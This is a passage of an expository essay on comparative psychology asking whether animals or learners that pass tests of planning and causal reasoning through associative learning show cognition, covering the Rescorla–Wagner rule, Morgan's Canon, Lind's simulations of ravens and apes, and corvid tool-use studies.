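# Does passing a test of cognition by associative learning show cognition?

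## Association, cognition and the tests meant to tell them apart

Associative learning strengthens or weakens links between stimuli, actions and outcomes according to experience. A dog that salivates at a bell has learned this way, and so has a rat that presses a lever for food. Psychologists usually contrast associative learning with cognition, meaning something closer to thought, such as planning ahead, working out a cause or drawing an inference. Comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and mind across species, have devised many tests to tell the two apart. These tests can also be called benchmarks, the term AI researchers use for standard tests of a capacity.

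Some systems pass these benchmarks even though they seem to learn only by association. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over what passing shows about an animal that seems to learn this way. The same argument has since extended to neural networks, including language models, which developers train first to predict text and then, usually, with feedback on their answers.

### Conditioning

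Ivan Pavlov's dogs needed no training to salivate at the smell of meat powder. Pavlov paired the powder with a neutral stimulus such as a bell, and after enough pairings the bell alone made the dogs salivate. This is called classical conditioning. The response stays much the same, but the dog acquires a new trigger for it.

Edward Thorndike shut cats in "puzzle boxes" whose doors opened when the cat lifted a lever. Lifting a lever is not an instinctive reaction to being shut in, so the cats had to learn it. His Law of Effect, published in 1911, was that a response followed by satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, and a response followed by discomfort less likely. Psychologists call this kind of learning instrumental or operant conditioning. It can produce behaviour that is not instinctive, so it is a serious alternative to reasoning as an explanation whenever an animal does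 something clever for a reward.

Early theorists supposed that two events become associated if they occur close together often enough. Mandelbaum and Millière (2025), in *Associationist Theories of Thought*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describe two experiments from the late 1960s that contradicted this, because rats learned little or nothing about a signal that was repeatedly paired with shocks. Leon Kamin taught rats that a light predicted a shock, then added a sound, so that the light and sound came together before every shock. The rats learned almost nothing about the sound, an effect psychologists call blocking. Robert Rescorla played a tone only when there were shocks, but also gave shocks without the tone. His rats connected the shocks with the experimental chamber rather than the tone.

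*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) reports that Kamin suspected animals learn about events only to the extent that the events surprise them. In 1972, Rescorla and Wagner turned this idea into an equation.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

In its simplest form the rule is:

ΔV = α × (λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a stimulus, roughly how far it leads the animal to expect the outcome, and ΔV is the change in that strength on a single trial. λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support, which is higher for an intense shock than for a mild one. ΣV adds up the strengths of all the stimuli present. The bracket is therefore the prediction error, the gap between the outcome that came and the outcome the animal expected. The learning rate, α, fixes how much of the gap one trial closes. (Navarro, in *RW1972*, sets out the fuller version, which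 multiplies one rate for the stimulus by another for the outcome.)

Suppose that a light comes before a shock, that λ is 100 and that the learning rate is 0.5.

| Trial | Strength before | Prediction error | Change | Strength after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

Learning is fast while the shock is a surprise and slows as the light comes to predict it. If a tone is added on the fourth trial, the light already accounts for 87.5, so the error is only 12.5, and light and tone gain 6.25 each. Together they now predict the shock completely, so the error is zero and the tone stays at 6.25 however often the pairing recurs. A tone paired with the shock by itself would have gained 50 on its first trial, so the model reproduces blocking. It also reproduces Rescorla's result if one treats the chamber as another stimulus, since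 the chamber is present for every shock and competes with the tone for the available strength.

People describe a learner of this sort as merely associative because it stores a number for each stimulus and corrects the numbers when they turn out wrong, but doesn't represent *how* the light and the shock are related. Even that description is disputed. Mandelbaum and Millière note that critics such as Jerry Fodor and Randy Gallistel think error correction already abandons the parsimony that recommended associationism, while associationism's defenders regard error correction as a refinement.

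The rule has long been used outside the animal laboratory. In 1988 Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower modelled how people learn categories with a simple neural network whose learning rule, the delta rule, is mathematically equivalent to Rescorla and Wagner's. They asked people to diagnose invented patients. One symptom was equally good evidence for a common disease and a rare one, but people who saw it diagnosed the rare disease more often. Siegel and Allan report that the network could reproduce this error. So the rule that describes how a rat learns about shocks also fits at least some human judgements, including mistaken ones.

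### What a cognitive explanation adds

In a cognitive explanation, behaviour results from representations and inference. The animal has a plan, a belief or a causal model, and acts on what it infers from it.

Associating green with toucans only makes a person likely to think of one when thinking of the other. The thought that *a toucan is green* attributes a colour to a bird, so it can be true or false and can serve as a premise. Associations and beliefs also respond differently to reasons. In Mandelbaum and Millière's example, an offer of $50,000 will not stop anyone associating salt with pepper. The traditional view is that only further experience can undo an association, such as repeatedly encountering salt without pepper. A good argument, however, should at least sometimes change a belief.

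Association and cognition offer competing explanations for success on tests of transitive inference, for example. Someone who learns that A is taller than B, and B taller than C, can infer that A is taller than C. Animals cannot be told the premises, so experimenters teach them through rewards. In a common design with five symbols, they reward a pigeon for pecking A when it appears beside B, B when it appears beside C, and so on down to D beside E. They then show B and D together for the first time. A pigeon that prefers B seems to have put the symbols in order and used that order to choose.

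An associative account predicts the same choice without assuming that the bird orders the stimuli. Pecking A is always rewarded, so the bird soon pecks A whenever it appears and rarely makes an unrewarded peck at B. D appears beside C, which attracts the bird less than A does, so the bird keeps making unrewarded pecks at D for longer. By the end of training, B has more associative strength than D, so the bird pecks B. The psychologist Clive Wynne concluded in 1995, in a passage that Siegel and Allan quote, that a model based on the Rescorla–Wagner rule could account for transitive inference "under all conditions in the literature".

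### Why no definition of cognition is agreed

*What is cognition?* (2019), by Bayne, Brainard and colleagues, gives eleven researchers' answers, which differ too much to settle such cases. For the philosopher Tim Bayne, a process is cognitive to the extent that it uses concepts, which a thinker can recombine and can use when the things they refer to are absent. For example, anyone who can think that the lion wants to eat her can also think that she wants to eat the lion, and can do so when no lion is present. For Barbara Webb, who works on animal behaviour and robotics, cognition is the ability to use a model to look ahead at possible actions and their results instead of repeating whatever has worked before. The psychologist Richard Byrne includes every process that acquires, stores or uses information. He expects that no experiment will ever show whether a behaviour is cognitive or learned,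 because he sees these as two approaches to behaviour rather than rival hypotheses about it. Thomas Suddendorf accepts a similarly broad definition and concludes that association is itself cognitive. The neuroscientist Bence Ölveczky would consider dropping the word "cognition".

Philosophers have searched more formally for a "mark of the cognitive", a set of conditions that all cases of cognition meet and nothing else does. In *Why can't we say what cognition is*, Facchin argues that no one can identify such a mark given the present state of cognitive science.

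Cecilia Heyes, another of the eleven, draws the most useful distinction, between "liberal" and "conservative" views of cognition. Liberals count any process that handles information adaptively and can usefully be modelled as computation. Conservatives reserve the word for processes that resemble human reasoning, with beliefs, desires and sentence-like representations. Her example is a well-known experiment in which rooks dropped stones into a tube of water to raise a floating worm within reach. The rooks were certainly cognitive in the liberal sense. Heyes sees no more reason to credit them with reasoning than to credit a rat that presses a lever for pellets, and she suspects that the paper reached a prestigious journal because people confused the two senses.

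The dispute over benchmarks only makes sense if "cognition" has something like its conservative meaning, because under the liberal meaning the lever-pressing rat is cognitive whether or not it passes a test. But people who use the conservative meaning disagree about which features of human reasoning count, and a bird could meet Webb's criterion without meeting Bayne's.

### Morgan's Canon and Standard Practice

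Without a definition, psychologists have relied on a rule about the burden of proof, which comes from C. Lloyd Morgan's *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Morgan had a dog that opened a gate by lifting the latch with its head. He knew that the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and had learned from its success, but a visitor might have supposed that it understood latches.

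His rule, now called Morgan's Canon, is that "in no case may we interpret an action" as the exercise of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the exercise of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". Morgan attributed "a very large percentage of the activities of animals" to association founded on sense-experience. He based the rule on evolution. Since higher faculties evolved from lower ones, any given animal may have only the lower ones, and the investigator needs good reason to suppose otherwise. He did not base it on simplicity, because he conceded that reasoning may often look like the simpler explanation and held that simplicity is no guarantee of truth. He also added a qualification that people often leave out, which is that the Canon does not forbid a higher interpretation of a particular act when there is already independent evidence that the animal has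 the higher process.

Modern researchers commonly rank association below cognition. Buckner (2011), in *Two Approaches to the Distinction between Cognition and 'Mere Association'*, calls the resulting method Standard Practice. Association is the default hypothesis, so a researcher who wants to explain an animal's behaviour cognitively must first use experimental controls to rule out associative explanations, even if the behaviour is what a cognitive animal would produce.

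Buckner defends the arrangement by arguing that association is nearly everywhere. Researchers have found basic conditioning in sea slugs, fruit flies and even rat spinal cords disconnected from the brain, whereas cognition is supposedly rarer and dependent on special neural machinery. It is therefore reasonable to check for the common cause before claiming the rare one. He also borrows a definition of "higher" from the philosopher Elliott Sober, by which one mechanism is higher than another if it makes possible everything the other does and something more. This definition makes the idea of a test fairly exact. A good test puts the animal in a situation where the extra ability should show, and if it does not, that counts against the cognitive explanation.

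Whether association deserves its privileged position is disputed, and scientists may not apply the Canon exactly as philosophers describe it. In a 2025 survey of more than 200 comparative psychologists, summarised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, respondents did not appear to see the Canon as distinguishing the associative from the cognitive.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

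Standard Practice works well only while there are things that associative learners cannot do. As models of association have grown more powerful, such things have become hard to find. Buckner describes the result as a crisis for the whole field. If association and cognition exclude each other, if associative models will probably eventually explain all behaviour, and if cognition's only role is to explain behaviour, then cognition probably does not exist.

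The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale each time an associative learner passes a particular benchmark. It then becomes impossible to hold all of the following:

1. Passing the test shows cognition.
2. A purely associative learner passes the test.
3. What is purely associative is not cognitive.

These three claims cannot all be true. If the test shows cognition and the associative learner passes, then that learner is cognitive, which contradicts the last claim. Yet each claim is attractive by itself. Nobody would have run the pigeon experiment without some belief that passing meant something, the model's success can be confirmed by calculation, and the opposition between association and cognition is a premise of Standard Practice.

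According to the first view, passing a test of cognition does not show cognition, and a test that a simple associative learner can pass is flawed. Such a learner passed tests of planning in simulations by the ethologist Johan Lind, so on this view a raven's pass on the same tests is weaker evidence of planning than it seemed.

Those who hold the second view still trust the test and think that a purely associative process can be cognitive. A rich enough set of associations might carry out planning or inference, much as a calculator adds by switching currents. The pigeon could then have made a transitive inference *by* acquiring associative strengths. Anyone who takes this view, though, faces the hard question of how rich the associations must be.

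On the third view, it is wrong to describe the learner as purely associative. Even if a large network is trained entirely by feedback, it could acquire internal structure that goes well beyond links between stimuli, actions and outcomes. In that case, no purely associative learner has passed the test. This is more plausible for a language model than for the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which has one number per symbol.

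The fourth view rejects the contest between associative and cognitive explanations that the other three accept. Its defenders deny that an associative explanation should be preferred merely because one is available, and some doubt that the two kinds of explanation compete at all. They think the success of Wynne's model establishes that pigeons *could* choose B by associative strength, but that finding out whether they do requires evidence about pigeons.

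## First view: if an associative learner passes, the test does not show cognition

A test can show cognition only if a learner without cognition would probably fail it. Supporters of the first view argue that several well-known tests do not meet this standard. Their clearest example is *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018), which simulated an associative learner going through the training and tests from two influential studies of planning, one on apes and one on ravens.

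Both studies used versions of the "spoon test", in which an animal must choose a tool now for a problem it will face later. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, a 2025 review, gives the usual reason for treating this as a test of planning: the animal has to keep possible future situations in mind and prepare for them. Lind's simulated learner could not represent future situations, so by that reasoning it should have failed.

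### The ape and raven studies

In *Apes save tools for future use*, Mulcahy and Call (2006) tested bonobos and orangutans. They trained five of each, according to *Scientific American*. The apes first learned to get a reward with a tool. In one task they inserted a tube into an apparatus, and in the other they used a hook to reach a bottle. They had at least eleven training trials with the tube and at least five with the hook.

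On a test trial the experimenters blocked access to the apparatus and offered the ape the right tool and three useless objects, so random choice would be correct 25% of the time. They then moved the ape to a waiting room and cleared away whatever it had left behind. After a delay they let the ape back in, and it could now use the right tool if it had kept it. The first two experiments used the tube, with delays of one hour and fourteen hours. The third used the hook, with a delay of one hour. The apes chose, carried and saved suitable tools more often than the baseline rate, and Mulcahy and Call called this "a genuine case of future planning".

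They also ran a fourth experiment to rule out conditioning. Apes that had not taken part in the earlier tests got a reward if they returned with the hook, but did not have to use it. If apes were repeating whatever had been rewarded, they should have learned to carry the hook here too. If they were saving the hook to use later, they should have brought it back less often. The apes returned with it on 2 of 16 trials.

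In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, Kabadayi and Osvath (2017) adapted the design for five hand-raised ravens, with four birds in each of two conditions. In the tool condition, a raven learned to drop a stone into an apparatus that released food. In the bartering condition, it learned to give a person a bottle cap as a token in exchange for food. Wild ravens do not barter and seldom use tools, so success would be hard to attribute to a hoarding instinct. The ravens had at least eight training trials with the stone and 35 with the token. Unlike the apes, they also handled the useless objects beforehand and could learn that these never brought food.

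Before testing, each raven either saw the baited apparatus when the bird had no stone, or met a person asking for a token it did not have. An hour later, in a different place, the raven chose from a tray that held the stone or token and three useless objects. In two of the four experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food that the bird could have at once, but the stone or token would earn it something better. The table lists the experiments in the order the ravens did them.

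| Experiment | Delay before use | Small food reward on tray | Chance | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | No | 25% | 89% | 99% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | Yes | 20% | 74% | 73% |
| 2 | 17 hours | No | 25% | 94% | 100% |
| 4 | None | Yes | 20% | 100% | 100% |

Kabadayi and Osvath put particular weight on the first trials, because a bird cannot have learned the answer from earlier trials of the test. Across the two conditions, the ravens chose the right object in all eight first trials and went on to use it in six.

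### A learner with two kinds of memory

Lind's model describes experience as a series of steps, in which an animal meets a stimulus S, performs a behaviour B and meets a new stimulus S′. Some stimuli, such as food, have an inborn value, u. The animal learns two further quantities. One is v, its estimate of how much it gains by performing a particular behaviour towards a particular stimulus. The other is w, the value that a stimulus acquires because of what tends to follow it. After each step both change:

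Δv(S→B) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)]

Δw(S) = α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

Each bracket is a prediction error, as in the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and α is again the learning rate. The new element, w, stands for conditioned reinforcement, the process by which a neutral stimulus becomes rewarding because it has preceded reward. Animal trainers rely on this process when they sound a click before giving food. After enough repetitions, an animal will work just to hear the click.

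A separate rule turns these values into choices:

Pr(B in S) = exp(β × v(S→B)) / Σ exp(β × v(S→B′))

The sum runs over all the behaviours available to the animal. The animal picks at random if β is zero, and nearly always picks the behaviour with the highest v if β is large. Lind set β to 1, so a behaviour whose v is one unit higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked, and one whose v is four units higher is about 55 times as likely.

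The sequence a raven learns in training shows how this produces something like planning. The raven sees the stone and takes it, reaches the apparatus, uses the stone and gets food. Lind used a learning rate of 0.2, a food value of 6 and a starting v of 1 for every behaviour. This example assumes that w starts at zero everywhere and ignores the small cost he attached to acting.

On the first pass, taking the stone leads only to the apparatus, which has no value yet. The prediction error is 0 − 1, so v for taking the stone falls from 1 to 0.8. Using the stone then leads to food, with a prediction error of 6 − 1, so v for using the stone rises from 1 to 2. Because the apparatus came before food, its w also rises, from 0 to 1.2.

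On the second pass the raven takes the stone and again reaches the apparatus, which now has a w of 1.2, so reaching it is a small reward in itself. The error for taking the stone is 1.2 − 0.8, so v rises from 0.8 to 0.88. The stone also acquires a w, of 0.24.

| | v for taking the stone | w of the stone | v for using the stone | w of the apparatus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
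| After first pass | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |
| After second pass | 0.88 | 0.24 | 2.8 | 2.16 |

Value has moved back one step on each pass, from the food to the apparatus and then from the apparatus to the stone. On the third pass, v for taking the stone reaches 1.14, above its starting value, and with enough repetition it approaches 6, the full value of the food. The raven then picks up the stone because doing so has become valuable, and the model includes no expectation of a meal in fifteen minutes.

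Without w, this cannot happen. The v equation is then the Rescorla–Wagner rule applied to actions, and v changes only according to the reward that immediately follows the behaviour. Using the stone still gains value because food follows at once, but the v for taking the stone drops from 1 to 0.8, then to 0.64, and on towards zero, as it does for taking a useless object. The small piece of food, which Lind valued at 2, becomes the most valuable item on the tray. In Lind's simulations without w, the learners did not come to prefer the right tool, and they increasingly took the small reward when there was one.

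The simplest form of association fails the spoon test, so an experimenter who considered only that form could reasonably have taken a pass as evidence of something more. Lind thinks this mistake is common. He argues that researchers often control only for the simplest forms of association, although most animals are capable of both classical and instrumental conditioning and his model merely combines the two.

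The same arithmetic weakens the argument from first trials. If each of a raven's eight training trials with the stone leads straight to food, v for taking the stone is about 3.1 before testing begins. Lind assumed that the ravens had five unrewarded encounters with the useless objects, which would lower v for taking one of those to about 0.3. Under the choice rule, a raven is then about seventeen times as likely to choose the stone as any one useless object on the first trial. Kabadayi and Osvath showed that the ravens had not picked up a habit during the test, but the ravens may still have learned the value of the stone before it.

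The model can also account for success after long delays. Lind treats v and w as long-term memories, like that of a dog that has learned to put toys in a basket and still knows how the next day. During a delay, his simulated animals experienced only an uneventful background, which hardly changed what they had learned about tools, so a delay of seventeen hours is not much harder for such a learner than one of fifteen minutes.

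### Where the simulations fit and where they do not

Lind ran each simulation with 500 simulated animals and the same learning settings, and the results followed the main patterns in both studies. The simulated apes improved over the two experiments with the tube and got worse when the hook replaced it. The simulated ravens did well in experiment 1, less well in experiment 3 and almost perfectly in experiment 4. They also outperformed the simulated apes, as the real ravens had outperformed the real apes. Lind attributes this gap to the ravens having had more training and having learned that the other objects were useless. This explanation is useful because a reader of the original studies might have taken the gap as a sign that ravens plan better than apes.

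The simulation matched the real ravens less well in three places. The real ravens did better with the stone than the simulated ones. Lind suggests that the hand-raised birds had an advantage because they were already used to people, objects and experiments, while the simulated ones started with no experience.

The simulation also differs from the real ravens in self-control. In the token condition, the simulated ravens almost never took the small reward. The real ones took it on 15 of 56 trials in experiment 3, and one bird took it half the time. Lind acknowledges that performance dropped further in the real birds than in the simulation, but he still counts the ravens' self-control as a success for the model. This is fair insofar as the model reproduces their general preference for passing up the small reward, but it overestimates how strong that preference is.

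The model's worst fit was to the fourth ape experiment, where the apes brought back the hook less often than it predicted. Lind could shrink the gap by increasing the model's penalty for carrying a tool. He also argues that the comparison Mulcahy and Call wanted to make with the third experiment was confounded. In the third experiment the apes got food by using the hook, which would give the hook a high value. In the fourth, a long time passed between picking up the hook and finding food, and nothing the ape did with the hook produced the food, so an associative learner would also have found the connection harder to learn. This explanation is plausible, but Lind offered it after the fact, and his simulation with its standard settings predicted a higher score. The result is weak evidence for either side because there were only 16 trials and two apes never attempted the problem.

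Lind concludes only that "one cannot rule out" that associative learning accounts for these studies completely. The press release from Stockholm University, where he works, went further and said that the study "rejects the idea" that ravens and great apes have human-like planning capacities. The simulations cannot support that claim, because an animal that did imagine the next day's meal would also choose the stone, and Lind did not compare his model with a model of such an animal. He showed that association is sufficient to produce roughly the behaviour that the experimenters saw. That is enough for the first view, which is a claim about the test. If an animal would pass whether or not it planned, its passing gives little reason to believe that it plans.

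### Does the effect of delay show foresight?

Kabadayi and Osvath had anticipated part of this objection. They reasoned that if the stone were merely a valued object, ravens should choose it equally often whether they could use it at once or only after fifteen minutes. The ravens chose the stone and token on about 74% of trials when they had to wait and on every trial when they did not. Kabadayi and Osvath concluded that the birds considered how long they would have to wait for the reward.

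Lind's simulated ravens showed the same rise, even though they could not estimate how far off anything was. He attributes the rise to differences in reward between the two experiments. Without a delay, every correct choice led straight to food. With a delay, the bird took the object, waited, and later had to take the object again before it could be rewarded, so by Lind's count only every second correct choice led to food. The object and the action therefore gained value faster in the experiment without a delay. The ravens also did that experiment last, after many more rewarded trials. To test sensitivity to delay, the experiments would have needed to hold the history of reward constant.

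Osvath had conceded a similar point about apes in *Great apes can defer exchange*, a 2013 study of chimpanzees and orangutans with Tomas Persson. They allowed that the apes might have selected the right item because it was a "heavily reinforced stimulus", and exchanged it later because they had learned that handing it over brought a reward. On that reading, the apes learned to choose the item and to use it separately, and did not choose it *in order to* use it.

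Osvath and Kabadayi (2018), however, continued to defend the raven study. In *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly*, they replied to its critics and defined flexible planning as deciding about a future that the animal cannot currently perceive, in a kind of task for which it has no predisposition. Lind accepts this definition and points out that his model satisfies it. The food is out of sight when the simulated raven picks the stone, and the raven has no inborn interest in stones. Yet the model "cannot simulate different outcomes mentally", in Lind's words, and it cannot travel mentally in time or reorganise what it has learned.

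This poses a dilemma for defenders of the raven study. If the definition is right, a pair of update equations can plan, and "planning" no longer implies anything like human foresight. If planning does require imagining a future, the definition is too weak, and so is any test built on it. Lind accepts that animals can show planning *behaviour* while remaining "stuck in time", a phrase he takes from the psychologist William Roberts.

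### How much can association learn?

Lind calls the neglect of such explanations an "associative learning paradox". By 2018, AI researchers had built systems that reached human level in video games and beat human masters at Go, chess and shogi, and they credited this success to learning rules closely related to his. Meanwhile, researchers in animal cognition often ignored associative learning or dismissed it as too crude to explain how a crow uses a tool. Lind asks why, if a system can master chess by associative learning, we should assume that a raven cannot learn to keep a stone in the same way. This comparison holds only if the game-playing systems are associative in the relevant sense, which is disputed. But his case about ravens does not depend on the comparison, because his own model is clearly simple and he tested it on the task the ravens were given.

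Enquist, Lind and Ghirlanda (2016) introduced the model in an earlier, more general paper, *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour*. They call it "chaining" because conditioned reinforcement links single behaviours into sequences. They argue that it can learn useful behaviour and, under certain conditions, behaviour close to the best possible.

Their argument starts from what an ideal learner would want to know, which is how much reward to expect after a given state S. Call this w*(S). It has to satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

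w*(S) = Σ P(S→S′) × [u(S′) + w*(S′)]

P(S→S′) is the probability of moving from S to each possible next state S′. The reward expected after S is the average, over all possible next states, of the next state's own reward plus the reward expected after it. Biologists use dynamic programming to solve such equations and work out an animal's best strategy. This technique requires complete knowledge of the environment and a great deal of computation, so nobody thinks a squirrel uses it.

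The w rule reaches much the same answer by experience. After each move from state S to a next state S′, it shifts w(S) a little towards u(S′) + w(S′), where w(S′) is the animal's current estimate of the value of S′. Over many repetitions, the states that come next more often affect w(S) more often, so the updates average over the next states as Bellman's equation does. The estimates settle close to the true values as long as the animal can tell the states apart, learns in small enough steps, keeps exploring and usually favours the behaviour with the higher estimated value.

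But the learner has to reach the reward by chance before the earlier steps can gain value from it. For a sequence of *l* steps with *m* possible behaviours at each step, where any mistake sends the animal back to the beginning, Enquist and colleagues calculate that learning takes at least *m* to the power *l* attempts. With ten behaviours and four steps, that is 10,000 attempts. An animal could not learn many useful sequences at that rate.

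An associative learner can learn a sequence much faster if it sometimes starts near the end. Trainers exploit this by teaching the last step first, then the one before it, which makes learning time proportional to the length of the sequence. Young chimpanzees in Bossou, Guinea, get similar help in learning to crack nuts, a sequence of five behaviours that they master when they are three and a half to five years old. A young chimpanzee might do some 40 things to a stone or a nut, so there are about 100 million possible sequences. But it occasionally steals an open nut from its mother, and most mistakes don't force it to start again. Enquist and colleagues simulated this with a 1% chance of a stolen nut and a 75% chance that a mistake didn't force a restart. The learner mastered nut-cracking in about 1,500 attempts, or one a day for four years. The underlying values grew throughout, but the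 skill itself appeared within about 100 attempts, quite suddenly, and an observer might easily have taken it for insight.

The best evidence Enquist and colleagues give that conditioned reinforcement actually controls animals' behaviour is an experiment by the psychologist Patricia Cronin in which pigeons learned to make the wrong choice. The birds could peck a red light or a green one. Red led to a yellow light, then a blue light, then food. Green led to a blue light, then a yellow light, then nothing. Because the pigeons saw blue just before eating, the model predicts that blue should become rewarding in its own right. Pecking green brought blue immediately, so the pigeons should come to prefer green. They chose green on about 90% of trials, and got no food on those trials. Enquist and colleagues regard such mistakes as a better test of a model than success, because there is usually only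 one way to behave optimally and any adequate mechanism will find it.

They also suggest that associative learning with some genetic guidance may be enough to explain how most, if not all, non-human animals come to behave optimally. *Social learning through associative processes* later extended the model to animals that learn from one another. These claims are much larger than the one about ravens, and there is less evidence for them. Lind excludes experiments on birds that store food, because his model cannot represent hunger and other changes of motivation. Some of those experiments look like good evidence for planning. In one, scrub jays stored food in places where they had learned to expect no breakfast. But *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of the field, notes that Canada jays did not do the same and that researchers disagree about how to interpret the positive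 results.

Animals that solve problems without relevant experience pose another challenge. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, a review of research on bird cognition, cites inexperienced chicks that walk away from an object they want in order to get around a barrier. Chaining alone cannot explain a correct first attempt. Enquist and colleagues can appeal to inborn predispositions, which their model allows for by giving some behaviours a high starting v or a high β. But if they appeal to a new predisposition for each success, their explanation no longer depends much on association.

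### Stones in water

There is a similar dispute over causal reasoning. The experiment with rooks and a floating worm, inspired by Aesop's fable of the crow and the pitcher, led to a series of studies with rooks, jays and New Caledonian crows. In a typical version, the bird can drop stones into a tube of water, which brings the food closer, or into a tube of sand, which has no effect. Most birds eventually chose the water. Some researchers took this as evidence that the birds understood something about cause and effect.

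In 2017 Stefano Ghirlanda and Lind reanalysed the published data and argued that the birds had solved the task by trial and error, helped by an initial preference for the kinds of object that happened to work. Hennefield, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-analytic techniques reveal that corvid causal reasoning in the Aesop's Fable paradigm*, looked more closely at five studies with a total of 28 birds. The original researchers had counted each trial, ending in food or failure, as one opportunity to learn. But a trial could include up to 17 drops, and after each one the bird could see whether the food had moved, so a bird that seemed to learn in a few trials might have had dozens of opportunities.

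When Hennefield and colleagues counted drops, they found no significant preference for water at the start. The odds of choosing water rose by about 4% with each drop, which compounds to a roughly twelvefold increase over 63 drops, the median number per bird and task. The birds learned at a similar rate to drop objects that sink instead of objects that float. In a third task, they had to choose solid objects over hollow ones. They showed no learning there because the odds were already about 57 to 1 in favour of solid objects at the start. The birds had previously been trained to drop stones, so they may have preferred objects that resembled stones.

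Hennefield and colleagues then examined whether the birds learned from both successful and failed drops. After dropping a stone into water, a bird was five times as likely to choose water again as to choose sand, but after dropping one into sand, it showed no significant tendency to switch to water. They argue that a bird that understood why stones raise water should also learn from failed drops, and these birds seemed to learn only from success. This counts against causal understanding, but it is not quite what Lind's rule predicts either. In his model, an unrewarded drop lowers v whenever v is above zero, so failures with sand should make a bird more likely to choose water, at least until it no longer expects anything from the sand.

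In their final analysis, Hennefield and colleagues looked for transfer between tasks. A bird that understood water displacement in one task should have an advantage in the next, but they found no significant sign of this. In another version, one of two tubes had a hidden connection to a third tube that held the food, so dropping stones into it raised the water around the food. Only one of twelve birds mastered this version, and none of five did when the connection was visible. The birds may simply have been looking for an effect where they dropped the stone, but that still falls far short of understanding displacement.

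Supporters of the causal interpretation reply that New Caledonian crows quickly learned to prefer water-filled tubes and large stones, but then failed control tasks in which the same tubes and objects were only arbitrary signs of where food was. They argue that if the birds were only forming associations, the arbitrary version should not have been harder. Hennefield and colleagues point out that animals are biologically prepared to learn some connections more easily than others. Rats made ill after a flavour and a sound, for example, come to avoid the flavour but not the sound. Quick learning is therefore poor evidence of reasoning, especially as nobody has specified how quick it would have to be. Hennefield and colleagues conclude that the Aesop's fable studies cannot distinguish trial-and-error learning from causal reasoning. Like Lind's, this conclusion is about the test, although their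 evidence about what the birds failed to learn also makes the causal interpretation less likely.

### A planning test with several useful tools

In the ape and raven studies, only one kind of object on the tray had ever brought a large reward. An animal could therefore pass the test by taking whatever it valued most, without considering what it would need. An obvious remedy is to offer several tools that have all been useful and to vary the problem the animal will face.

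In a 2018 experiment, children saw a problem and then chose between two objects. Both objects had high value for them, but only one would solve the problem. Children under five chose at chance, although they could remember which problem they had seen. Young children can therefore pass an ordinary spoon test without the foresight it is supposed to measure.

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) gave crows a test of this type. The team, which included Thomas Suddendorf, a critic of the raven study, registered its methods in advance. The crows learned to use a stick to get food from a tube, a stone to collapse a platform, and a hook to operate a dispenser. They then learned the order of events with only the tube. A crow saw the baited apparatus for a minute, then moved to a compartment where the apparatus was out of sight. Five minutes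 later it chose one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a small piece of apple. Ten minutes after that, it could return to the apparatus with its choice.

In the test, the crows saw either the platform or the dispenser, in alternation. Recent training had made the stick the most rewarded object, so a crow choosing by value alone should have taken the stick and been wrong every time. Four of the nine crows reached the test. One chose correctly on 9 of 10 trials, two on 7 and the last on 3, where guessing would average 2. The crows might have learned in training to ignore the ball and the apple, which would make a guess more likely to be right, but the three birds that scored 7 or more still beat chance when the team counted only the three tools as options.

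Lind's model, as he set it up for the ravens, would fail this test because it chooses according to the stimuli in front of it, and the tray looked the same whether the platform or the dispenser was coming. To succeed, an associative learner would have to retain some trace of the apparatus for five minutes and use it to choose. Enquist and colleagues say that their model could store values for pairs of successive stimuli, which would help, but also that most animals have a poor working memory for arbitrary stimuli. Clark's nutcrackers, which can remember for months where they hid thousands of seeds, forget the colour of a light after about a minute. If crows are similar, five minutes is a long time for them to remember the apparatus.

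The crows could still have chosen the right tool by association. During training each crow had used the stone on the platform and the hook in the dispenser, so seeing an apparatus might have reminded it of the matching tool and made that tool more attractive when the tray arrived. This would not require any thought about what would happen ten minutes later. Boeckle and colleagues consider associative explanations unlikely, because of the delays and because the crows had never gone through this sequence with these tools, but they "cannot completely rule out" one.

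Other work with the same birds makes a purely associative explanation harder to defend but does not rule it out. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems*, Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues (2019) tested crows on problems in which they had to use one tool to get another, with the stages out of sight of each other. The team checked whether crows went directly from picking up a tool to the right apparatus, to distinguish planning in advance from working things out along the way. One crow, Saturn, did so on all 20 trials. But Saturn also scored 3 out of 10 on the planning test, so whatever enabled it to solve the metatool problem did not carry over to that test.

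Boeckle and colleagues suggest a further control in which the experimenter shows a crow the baited apparatus, then removes or destroys it while the crow watches, before offering the tray. A crow preparing for the future should now ignore the tool and take the apple, whereas one that had merely linked each apparatus with its tool would have no reason to change its choice.

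## Second view: association can be the way cognition is carried out

Supporters of the second view question the assumption, common in the debate over the crows, that if the crows chose their tools by association, they did not plan. Perhaps the sight of the dispenser activated a link to the hook, and perhaps activating such links is how a crow plans. In that case, an associative learner could pass a sound test of planning.

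Supporters of this view still have to say which associative learners qualify, or else credit sea slugs with cognition along with crows.

### Two senses of "associative"

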